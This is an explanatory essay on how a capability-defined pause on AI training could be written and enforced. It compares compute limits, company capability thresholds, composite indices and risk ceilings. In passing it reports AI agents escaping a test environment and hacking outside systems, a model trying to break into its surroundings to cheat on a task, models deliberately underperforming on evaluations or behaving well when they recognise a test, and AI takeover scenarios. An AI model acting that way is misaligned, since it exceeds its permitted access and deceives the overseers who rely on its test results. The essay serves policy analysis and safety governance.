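# Defining an AI Training Pause by Dangerous Capability

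## What would a pause defined by capability forbid?

A capability-defined pause forbids training, or continuing to train, any AI model at or above a stated level of capability (the line). Other proposals for slowing AI limit the money, chips or computation that go into a model. A capability-defined pause limits what the model can do, so a company that trains a model up to the line or past it breaks the rule, however small or cheap the model was.

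The best-known and simplest call for such a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, released eight days earlier. The 31,810 people who signed the letter wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. AI research in general could continue.

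"More powerful than GPT-4" is useful as a threshold in one respect, because GPT-4 existed and anyone with access could compare a new model with it. But the signatories left open several questions that must be settled before anyone can apply the phrase. They did not specify which abilities count, and a new model might write better code than GPT-4 but give worse medical advice. They also did not say whether a tiny improvement is enough, or whether the comparison is with GPT-4 alone or with GPT-4 given a web browser and a week of expert coaching. In addition, the pause was meant to cover systems that did not exist yet, whose power nobody had measured. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not explain how verification would work.

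Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated the call as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". It answered the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful" means by saying that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold of computation. When pressed for a definition, the institute had replaced a limit on capability with a limit on computation, which is a different rule because a company knows how large a run will be before it starts but learns how powerful the model is only afterwards. The new limit still lacked a number, because OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, and the companies did not pause.

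### How developers train and test a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a procedure that changes them a little at a time, rather than choosing each one. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text or other data from a vast collection, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model acquires skills such as chemistry and programming because they help with prediction, without anyone aiming pretraining at them in particular.

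Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or finished tasks. Post-training usually takes less computation than pretraining, but it can greatly change what the model can do in practice. Throughout training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one as a model in its own right.

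Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a planned run, it is roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of that much computation at around a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train.

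A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a set of deliberately vulnerable servers and count how many it can break into, without testing whether it would attack one unprompted. Scores depend partly on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A model can therefore score poorly because it lacks the capability or because the evaluator put too little effort into elicitation.

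### Three rules that people confuse

Discussions of AI policy use the word "threshold" for at least three rules, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An input limit forbids training runs above a certain size. The most detailed example is MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to stop anyone from making an existing model much more capable. Inspectors would enforce these limits by finding and monitoring the chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to hide in the thousands.

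A capability threshold is a level in a developer's own safety policy that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. It works quite differently from a capability-defined pause, although the two use the same vocabulary. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that models reaching such thresholds warrant closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger protection. Its example of a dangerous ability is giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. In the Forum's account, a model with that ability may pose an unacceptable risk without mitigation, but the developer may keep the model if it mitigates the risk. Governments can also respond to a model's capabilities by restricting who may use it. Fortune (2026) reported that officials saw in GPT-5.6 abilities like those that had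 earlier led to restrictions on Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI therefore had to postpone general release and limit access by tier.

A capability-defined pause measures capability, as a capability threshold does, and forbids training, as an input limit does. The measure and the consequence are separate choices, so a compute figure can also serve only as a trigger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a compute threshold as a way for regulators to identify models that deserve attention, and does not suggest that the law must then impose a ban.

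A hypothetical training run shows the difference. Suppose a company pretrains a model, Heron, for three months with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then post-trains it for two weeks with another 10^25. The dangerous capability is attacking a power grid's control software without human help. The company tests a checkpoint for this ability at the end of each month of pretraining, and all three fail. Post-training teaches Heron to use software tools and persist at long tasks, and it then succeeds in six out of ten attempts. Three regulators each apply a different rule to this run.

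| Rule | What the company must know | When it can know | Result for Heron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input limit: no run above 10^26 FLOP | Planned compute | Before the run starts | Legal throughout, at 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Capability threshold: grid attacks trigger safeguards | Test results | After the final tests | The company keeps Heron, guards its weights and restricts access |
| Capability-defined pause: no model that can attack a grid | What the model will be able to do | With certainty, only after training | The company has broken the rule |

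The rules also give different results if the example changes slightly. If a rival reaches the same skill a year later with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it is even further below the input limit, but the capability-defined pause applies to it exactly as it did to Heron. If a weather service spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a forecasting model that could not carry out an attack, the input limit forbids the training, but neither capability rule does. MIRI anticipates such cases and allows for exemptions, including for self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

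### From GPT-4 to "pacing"

The next large public call set a much higher capability threshold. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to an institute newsletter, it received almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. Unlike the earlier call, it sets no six-month term and does not use an existing model as a reference point.

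The line is loosely defined here as well. The text published with the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's press release defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. An AI that beat every human at two thirds of such tasks, and lost at the rest, would be forbidden under the press release's wording but permitted under the statement's. This hardly matters for a petition, but an inspector would need to know which definition applied.

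Scher and colleagues at MIRI offer their agreement as an example of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice. It combines the limit of 10^24 FLOP with restrictions on research, so a demand about capability again became a rule about compute. They write that they would ideally place thresholds directly on capabilities, but they settle for FLOP because a regulator can define and enforce a FLOP limit before a dangerous model exists. Since nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, they set the limit below the training compute of some models already in use, which they do not consider dangerous in the relevant sense.

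In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

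The employees named no level of capability, though, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They asked for the means to slow down, which they said the world lacks. This request is more modest than the one made in 2023, and perhaps better informed, since the earlier signatories asked for a verifiable pause as though verification were available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also wrote about how fast companies improve their models and did not set a capability limit.

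About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, defined pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction. This definition restores the capability line but adds a schedule for crossing it. A pause defined by capability is then a special case of pacing, in which developers may not cross the line yet. The forecasters think aggressive pacing should begin at about the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for reaching that point run from 2027 to 2030.

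They would have the government regulate mostly compute. Their simplest option is to temporarily halt all improvement of frontier models. One way to enforce this, they suggest, is to make companies spend all their compute on serving existing models to customers. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. Capability measurements would then be used to check whether those shares were slowing progress enough. Only one variant bases a prohibition directly on a capability level. It would bar companies from using models above a certain score to do AI research, but not from creating such models.

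### Why capability is the attractive target

The main reason to define a pause by capability, even if every attempt to put it into practice drifts towards compute, is that compute is an unreliable measure of danger. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models that take a great deal of it pose little danger and some that take little could pose a lot. A rule about capability also catches gains from better data, better algorithms and post-training, which a count of operations can miss.

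A compute limit becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and its staff think the recent trend is faster. If the fall continues at the threefold rate, a fixed limit of C FLOP permits, after t years, capabilities that would have required C × 3^t FLOP at the start. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so by this arithmetic someone could match it under a limit of 10^24 after about fifteen months. To keep the permitted capability constant, a regulator would have to either cut the limit to a third every year or stop the research that makes training more efficient. MIRI proposes the latter, which is a large addition to a rule about chips. A pause defined by capability doesn't need that addition to keep its meaning, because a ban on models that can attack a power grid forbids the same models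 in 2030 as in 2026.

The advantage is real but easily overstated. Cheaper training doesn't require rewriting the rule, but it makes the rule harder to enforce, since more companies can reach the line each year. The Frontier Model Forum also calls capability an indirect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who can use a model and how. A model that can design a pathogen is less dangerous on an isolated computer in a guarded laboratory than on the open internet, but a ban on creating it treats both cases the same. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would rather limit the estimated risk itself, if assessors could estimate it competently and resist pressure from the companies. Capability is more closely tied to danger than compute is, and at present it is easier to measure than risk.

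The serious difficulty is that a capability-defined pause forbids training based on what the resulting AI can do. As MIRI's staff point out, nobody can know that for sure until the AI has been trained, and by then a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. Under an input limit, a company can tell whether a run is legal when it plans the run. Heron's developer could have fully intended to obey a capability-based rule and still have broken it, because three months of checkpoints did not show what two weeks of post-training would add.

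To comply deliberately, a developer needs a line precise enough to test against, such as a benchmark score, a list of forbidden tasks or a limit on how well a model may predict text. It must forecast from smaller runs or early checkpoints where the full run will end up, and stop far enough below the line to allow for error in that forecast. Then the developer or an outside inspector must show that the model is below the line and has not merely done badly in the tests. If forecasts are accurate, a capability-defined pause can work almost like an input limit, but target dangerous models more precisely. If forecasts are poor, developers must either stop far below the line, giving up many harmless models, or find out that they have crossed it by testing a model that already has the forbidden ability.

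## How can the forbidden level be written down?

A capability-defined pause works only if two competent inspectors who examine the same model agree on whether it exceeds the forbidden level. Proposals so far define that level by a named model that nobody may surpass, a list of dangerous abilities, a score on a composite index, or a ceiling on estimated risk. A good definition would have clear wording, a measurement that outsiders can repeat, and a close connection to harm, but the definitions that are easiest to measure tend to have the weakest connection to harm.

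### A named model

The 2023 open letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" needs to be more precise, but most of the missing details are easy to specify. A rule could name an exact version of the reference model, a fixed list of tests, and the tools and computing budget each model may use. It could also state whether a new model counts as more powerful if it scores higher on one test or only if it scores higher on most of them. Anyone with access to both models could then repeat the comparison, as long as someone keeps the reference model running after its developer retires it.

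A limit set at GPT-4 is poorly tied to harm, because GPT-4 was the newest model when the letter appeared and nothing about it marks where danger begins. Even within one field, a model can be clearly "more powerful" at one task and less clearly so at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, that put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, which are working attacks on a software flaw. Its advantage at finding the flaws, on a fixed budget, was less clear.

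The AI Futures Project suggests a variant that sets the limit by a model's age instead of by comparison with a reference model. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would need a date instead of a test score, but would still have to decide which uses count as AI research. The rule would restrict use but not training, and the permitted level would rise automatically as models got older.

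### Dangerous abilities

Developers have done most of the work of describing dangerous abilities, in the capability thresholds of their safety policies. The table lists the thresholds of the three largest companies. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are those that Anterola and colleagues quoted the same month. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using the model. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its lower and upper thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

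| Domain | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: the model can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
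| Novel biological and chemical weapons | CB-2: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | Critical: the model helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or does the engineering without people | No level |
| Cyberattack | No level | High: the model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
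| Automated AI research | The model could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" plausibly because of automation | The model delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

The link to harm is much tighter here than with a named model, but much depends on how words such as "significantly" are read, and Anthropic has already had trouble with such wording. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 fell short of this level but conceded that the wording, taken "at face value", already fitted Opus 4.7 and many other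 models, as Anterola and colleagues report. In May it rewrote the level "to better track the threat model of concern".

The new wording is far more specific. It describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team take a weapon from design to release without the help of a world-class specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic adds that the weapon must be capable of effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, and that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

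This correction was reasonable in a policy that triggers safeguards, but if the old wording had defined a pause, it would, read literally, have outlawed many models already in use. The company that rewrote it had just tested its own model, so it would also have been changing a law it might have broken.

The consequences of crossing a line also affect how readily companies admit to it. Anthropic provisionally declared CB-1 crossed in May 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists what Anthropic must maintain at its biological levels: filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. A company can accept those requirements on a suspicion. If it had to give up the model instead, it would have every reason to argue,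 from the same ambiguous evidence, that the model was still below the line.

Measuring help also requires a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's example for novel weapons is a world with the AI of 2023. For cyber capabilities, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and OpenAI specifies none. A new model appears to give less help when it is compared with a later baseline.

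For AI research, companies have mostly defined the forbidden level as a rate of progress. Anthropic's threshold is a year that brings as much progress as two years normally would, where the normal rate is the fastest sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective scale grows ninefold, and the doubled rate would require 81-fold growth. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. These details make the definition clearer, but it describes the progress of a company or an industry, which testing a single checkpoint can't measure. Anthropic's alternative test, whether a model can fully replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost, at least describes something a model can do.

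None of this amounts to a pause, although Anthropic comes close in one case. It promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research level and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a level has been passed, but a regulator would have to specify those evaluations in advance.

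### A common minimum

Each company writes its own levels and mostly tests its own models, so Anterola and colleagues tried to derive shared minimum levels that an outsider could check. Companies could still adopt stricter ones. For misuse, they translate the companies' wording into expected harm per year. They list the routes by which attackers cause damage, and for each route they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

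where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. The model's contribution is the harm with the model minus the harm without it, added up over all the routes.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They then suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of the added attempts succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Ten such routes together add $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model. Anterola and colleagues compare this total with a $1 billion reference point from California's AI safety law SB-53, which applies that figure to a single incident.

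They say that most of these inputs are their own estimates, fitted to a total for global cybercrime of $500 billion a year that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A more awkward problem is that a strict limit on expected harm would cover models long before they became good at hacking. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and commonplace malware. By the same calculation, a model that never completes a full network intrusion still adds $49.9 billion, roughly fifty times the reference point.

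The proposed cyber minimum rests on a test in which evaluators place the model in a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and give it a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. If the model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, its developer must add safeguards. None of the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. A common minimum would have treated the two models alike, but OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and restricted access to its riskier uses, while Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which no longer had a cyber level.

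This is the best-specified line in any of the proposals, but whether a model crosses it still depends heavily on the details of the test. The success rate rises with the token budget and shows no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens may succeed with more. Anterola and colleagues also want the number of attempts fixed in advance, and they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

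The rule would have been out of date as a pause trigger when it was published, because two models had already crossed it. Anterola and colleagues envisage higher steps for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and for breaking into well-defended targets without help, but they give an exact trigger only for the lowest step.

Their method also favours restricting release over forbidding training. By their figures, a model whose weights anyone can download does twice as much harm as one the public can use only through the company's servers, and a model kept inside the company does almost none. Anyone arguing for a ban on training must therefore rely on dangers that this calculation mostly leaves out, such as the model acting on its own, or assume that someone is likely to steal the model.

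In biology they offer no figure, for two reasons. First, researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against records, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that nobody can observe how often each stage succeeds. Second, no existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and relevant to the whole process from planning to release. On a well-known virology test, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%, so the models have already passed a line drawn at expert performance. But an attacker must also acquire materials, prepare the agent and deliver it, and knowledge alone may not help much with those stages.

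Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of participants' protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues define a future minimum as a rise in the chance of success beyond a preset ratio, for example twofold, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the help concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery. Experts have not yet produced the estimates for those stages.

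For AI research, the proposed minimum is progress at least five times the normal rate, caused by a model and lasting at least three months. This reconciles levels set by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anterola and colleagues read Anthropic's level as progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which gains one extra year of normal progress. Progress at OpenAI's level, five times the normal rate, gains the same extra year in three months. They adopt OpenAI's version because it requires a more advanced model, and a company that accepts either version can accept the weaker restriction. By the same reasoning, a common minimum built from the companies' own levels will always be the most permissive of them.

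The rule divides the rise in a company's score on a capability index between two of its leading models by the time between their releases, then compares the result with the company's earlier trend. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's score rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, which is below the proposed minimum. It is above the factor of two in Anthropic's own wording, but the period covers only four and a half months, and the index does not show how much of the rise was due to automated research.

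Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking. The rise in score with Mythos Preview occurred before the model was available to help anyone. A government could use such a rule to find that a company had advanced too fast, but not to identify a model that the company must not train.

### A composite score

The index in that calculation is modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues developed in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can rank weak and strong models on the same scale, and it keeps working until models have mastered every benchmark in it. Scores have risen fairly steadily over time, which would help a developer predict them.

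A threshold of 160 would be short to write down, but it would mean little until the rule also fixed the list of benchmarks. Anthropic calculated the figures above with its own selection, and it warns that they are not comparable with Epoch's public scores. The list cannot stay fixed for long either, because models eventually master the benchmarks and Epoch must add new ones. Ho and colleagues found that the speed of progress depends little on the choice of benchmarks, as Anterola and colleagues note. But a model could still score 159 on one list and 161 on another, so the choice could determine whether it crosses the threshold.

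The index is only loosely connected to harm, because a model can gain the same number of points by improving at mathematics or at hacking. The AI Futures Project proposes to tighten the connection by focusing the index on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and to include private benchmarks that companies cannot prepare for. It also warns that companies might try to make their models underperform. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by having AI systems review the company's development work for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

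The AI Futures Project would use the index mainly to adjust the shares of computing power reserved for customers and for published safety research, without drawing a line. The government would base these adjustments on companies' scores, including those of unreleased models. An index suits this job better than it suits a ban, because a regulator that sets a share slightly too high when the score is a few points wrong can correct it later. Under a ban, those few points decide whether a model may exist. The forecasters also propose capping the score of models that companies use for AI research, but they think a fixed cap would be feasible within a single country only if it were fairly high.

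### A level of risk

The forbidden level can be written as a limit on risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold as a limit stated in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use such limits. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, and suggests a cap on the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in any one month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk for the coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company was within the limit.

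The forecasters illustrate the ceiling with deliberately rough numbers. They suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. They also suppose that racing through that period carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take control, and that careful regulation reduces this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier, they say, each could run a risk of about 1% a month. This is right if the period stays at 18 months, because a 0.94% risk in each of the 54 company-months compounds to 40%. But regulation would presumably lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only about 0.57% a month.

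The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is enormous, and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It argues for the ceiling because it would give companies an incentive to make AI safer. A company could stay under the ceiling by using an AI design that was ten times less efficient but safer, or by improving its monitoring, and neither would help it under an index cap.

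A risk ceiling is hard to apply because existential risk is hard to measure. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of crashes and near misses, but an assessor of existential risk would have no past cases to calibrate against. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The experts supported using risk thresholds to inform decisions about release (+1.22), but were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether exceeding one should lead to a strict rule such as a ban. Most agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking (+1.23). A capability-defined pause is a strict rule, so for now a risk ceiling is better used to help choose the line than as the line itself.

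### One model under four definitions

Heron, the hypothetical model discussed earlier, succeeded in six out of ten attacks on a power grid's control software. Four hypothetical regulators each define the forbidden level differently. The first compares Heron with Osprey, an existing general-purpose model.

| The line | Heron's result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model may beat Osprey on most of forty fixed tests | Heron wins eleven, including every test of hacking | Permitted |
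| No model may complete a grid attack in any of ten attempts | Six successes | Forbidden |
| No model may score above 155 on a fixed version of the index | 149 | Permitted |
| No company may run a risk of catastrophe above 1% a month | Three assessors estimate 0.2%, 0.6% and 3.1%, an average of 1.3% | Forbidden in its present use |

Suppose another model, Plover, writes and reasons far better than Heron but cannot hack. It beats Osprey on 33 tests, scores 158 on the index, fails every grid attack and gets an average risk estimate of 0.5%. All four verdicts are the opposite of Heron's. The named model and the index track general ability, while the other two definitions track danger if someone has thought of the danger and can test or estimate it. The grid rule would not cover a Heron that had learned to attack water treatment plants instead.

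The risk verdict is also the easiest to change without altering the model. If Heron's developer moves it to an isolated computer and the estimates fall to 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.8%, the average is 0.4% and the company is within the limit. Even before the move, most of the assessors put the risk within the limit. One high estimate pushed the average over it, and a regulator who used the median would have permitted Heron from the start.

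### Who should choose the line

These choices give whoever writes the rule a lot of discretion. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements about thresholds. Most of them came from an advisory network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The experts firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (+1.08). The survey is now two years old and only 116 people finished it, but the concern about conflicts of interest still matters. The second most widely supported statement was that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54).

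The experts' support for pausing depended a lot on the wording. Schuett and colleagues distinguished capability thresholds, which take account of safeguards, from "red lines", which are capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A capability-defined pause uses something close to a red line. The experts agreed that a company should stop development if it crosses a red line (+1.27). They agreed only weakly with using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause (+0.50), and that statement was among the most divisive in the survey.

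The experts would accept a pause at a red line, but today's detailed wording comes from companies and describes capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues start from that wording. They concede that outsiders could partly verify their cyber minimum but that no one has the authority to enforce it. SB-53, for instance, penalises a developer for failing to follow a published framework that the developer itself wrote.

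## Is a breach found only after training found too late?

A regulator can word the line perfectly and still learn of a breach only when the forbidden model already exists. This is why MIRI's Technical Governance Team settled for a limit on FLOP. Its argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can know what an AI is able to do until training has finished.
2. A developer who breaks a capability rule therefore finds out only when the forbidden model exists.
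3. If that model is dangerous, it may be impossible to contain.
4. The rule should therefore limit something that people can measure and enforce before training, and compute fits.

MIRI adds that developers are less likely to cross a FLOP limit by accident.

### Breaking the rule and creating the danger

The first step is too strong as it stands. Capability builds up during training, so a developer can test checkpoints or try to forecast the result from smaller runs. Testing after training doesn't give certainty either, since MIRI's staff concede that evaluators often fail to draw out what finished models can do. The second step depends on how much capability a model can gain between informative tests. A developer that tests rarely and forecasts badly may well cross the threshold without noticing.

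A model can cross the regulator's line without being dangerous, though. Suppose the danger is a model that can attack a power grid unaided, and the regulator forbids any model that completes even half the steps of such an attack. A model that completes two thirds of them breaks the rule but still can't attack a grid, so its developer has found the breach after training but before building a dangerous model. Deciding how far below the danger to draw the line is hard, but a regulator can leave a margin, as MIRI does by setting its FLOP limit so low. MIRI's staff compare the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who should brake hard.

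A FLOP limit doesn't avoid the problem of late discovery either. MIRI's staff call their own limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, would not be enough to train a superintelligence. If they are wrong, a developer could obey the law throughout and still learn what it had made only by testing it. A FLOP limit's remaining advantages are that outsiders can monitor chips and that a company knows before training whether a run is legal.

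### Who could do harm with an unreleased model

MIRI's third step, that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain, depends on the kind of harm.

A model can't be misused until the developer releases it, a thief copies the weights, or an insider uses it from within the company. If none of these has happened when the test results arrive, the developer still has time to act. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a column written when GPT-4 was still a current model, rests on this assumption. It recommends using compute only to choose which models to test, then restricting those models based on the results. The column rejects some rival thresholds, such as a model's number of users, because regulators can measure many of them only after deployment, which is "too late to catch potential dangers". MIRI considers the end of training already too late, because it mainly fears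 a system that could escape human control.

Loss of control can happen without theft or release, because a model could act on its own during training, testing or internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached real systems outside the company. For this kind of harm, even finding a breach at the end of training may be too late. Heron, the hypothetical model that learned to attack power grids, acquired the skill at some point during two weeks of post-training, when it was already using software tools. It could have started misbehaving then, before the final test.

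On the other hand, a capability line is an imprecise safeguard against loss of control, which also depends on what a model tends to do. In a simulated test by OpenAI, a model given a very hard task could cheat by breaking into the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra, a later model with much stronger hacking skills, never tried. A cautious regulator could not rely on this result, since OpenAI was testing its own product and a model might behave well because it recognises a test. But OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its highest cyber level. Astra was the first model it placed at that level, and the agents in the July incident did not include Astra, so a ban on models at that level would not have covered those agents.

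Developers can also reduce the danger without waiting for test results by isolating every large run from the start, as if it might produce a forbidden model. Isolation is expensive, and until the summer of 2026 OpenAI had done only part of it.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest real case to a breach discovered after the fact. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability levels, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, it must "halt further development".

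On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after internal evaluations over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

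OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared eleven days later. By then, some training and testing of Astra had resumed in the new environments, but a significant number of other jobs were still waiting, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It later explained that it made the two-week stop after the July incident to secure its training systems. The longest complete halt described here therefore followed an accident rather than a test score.

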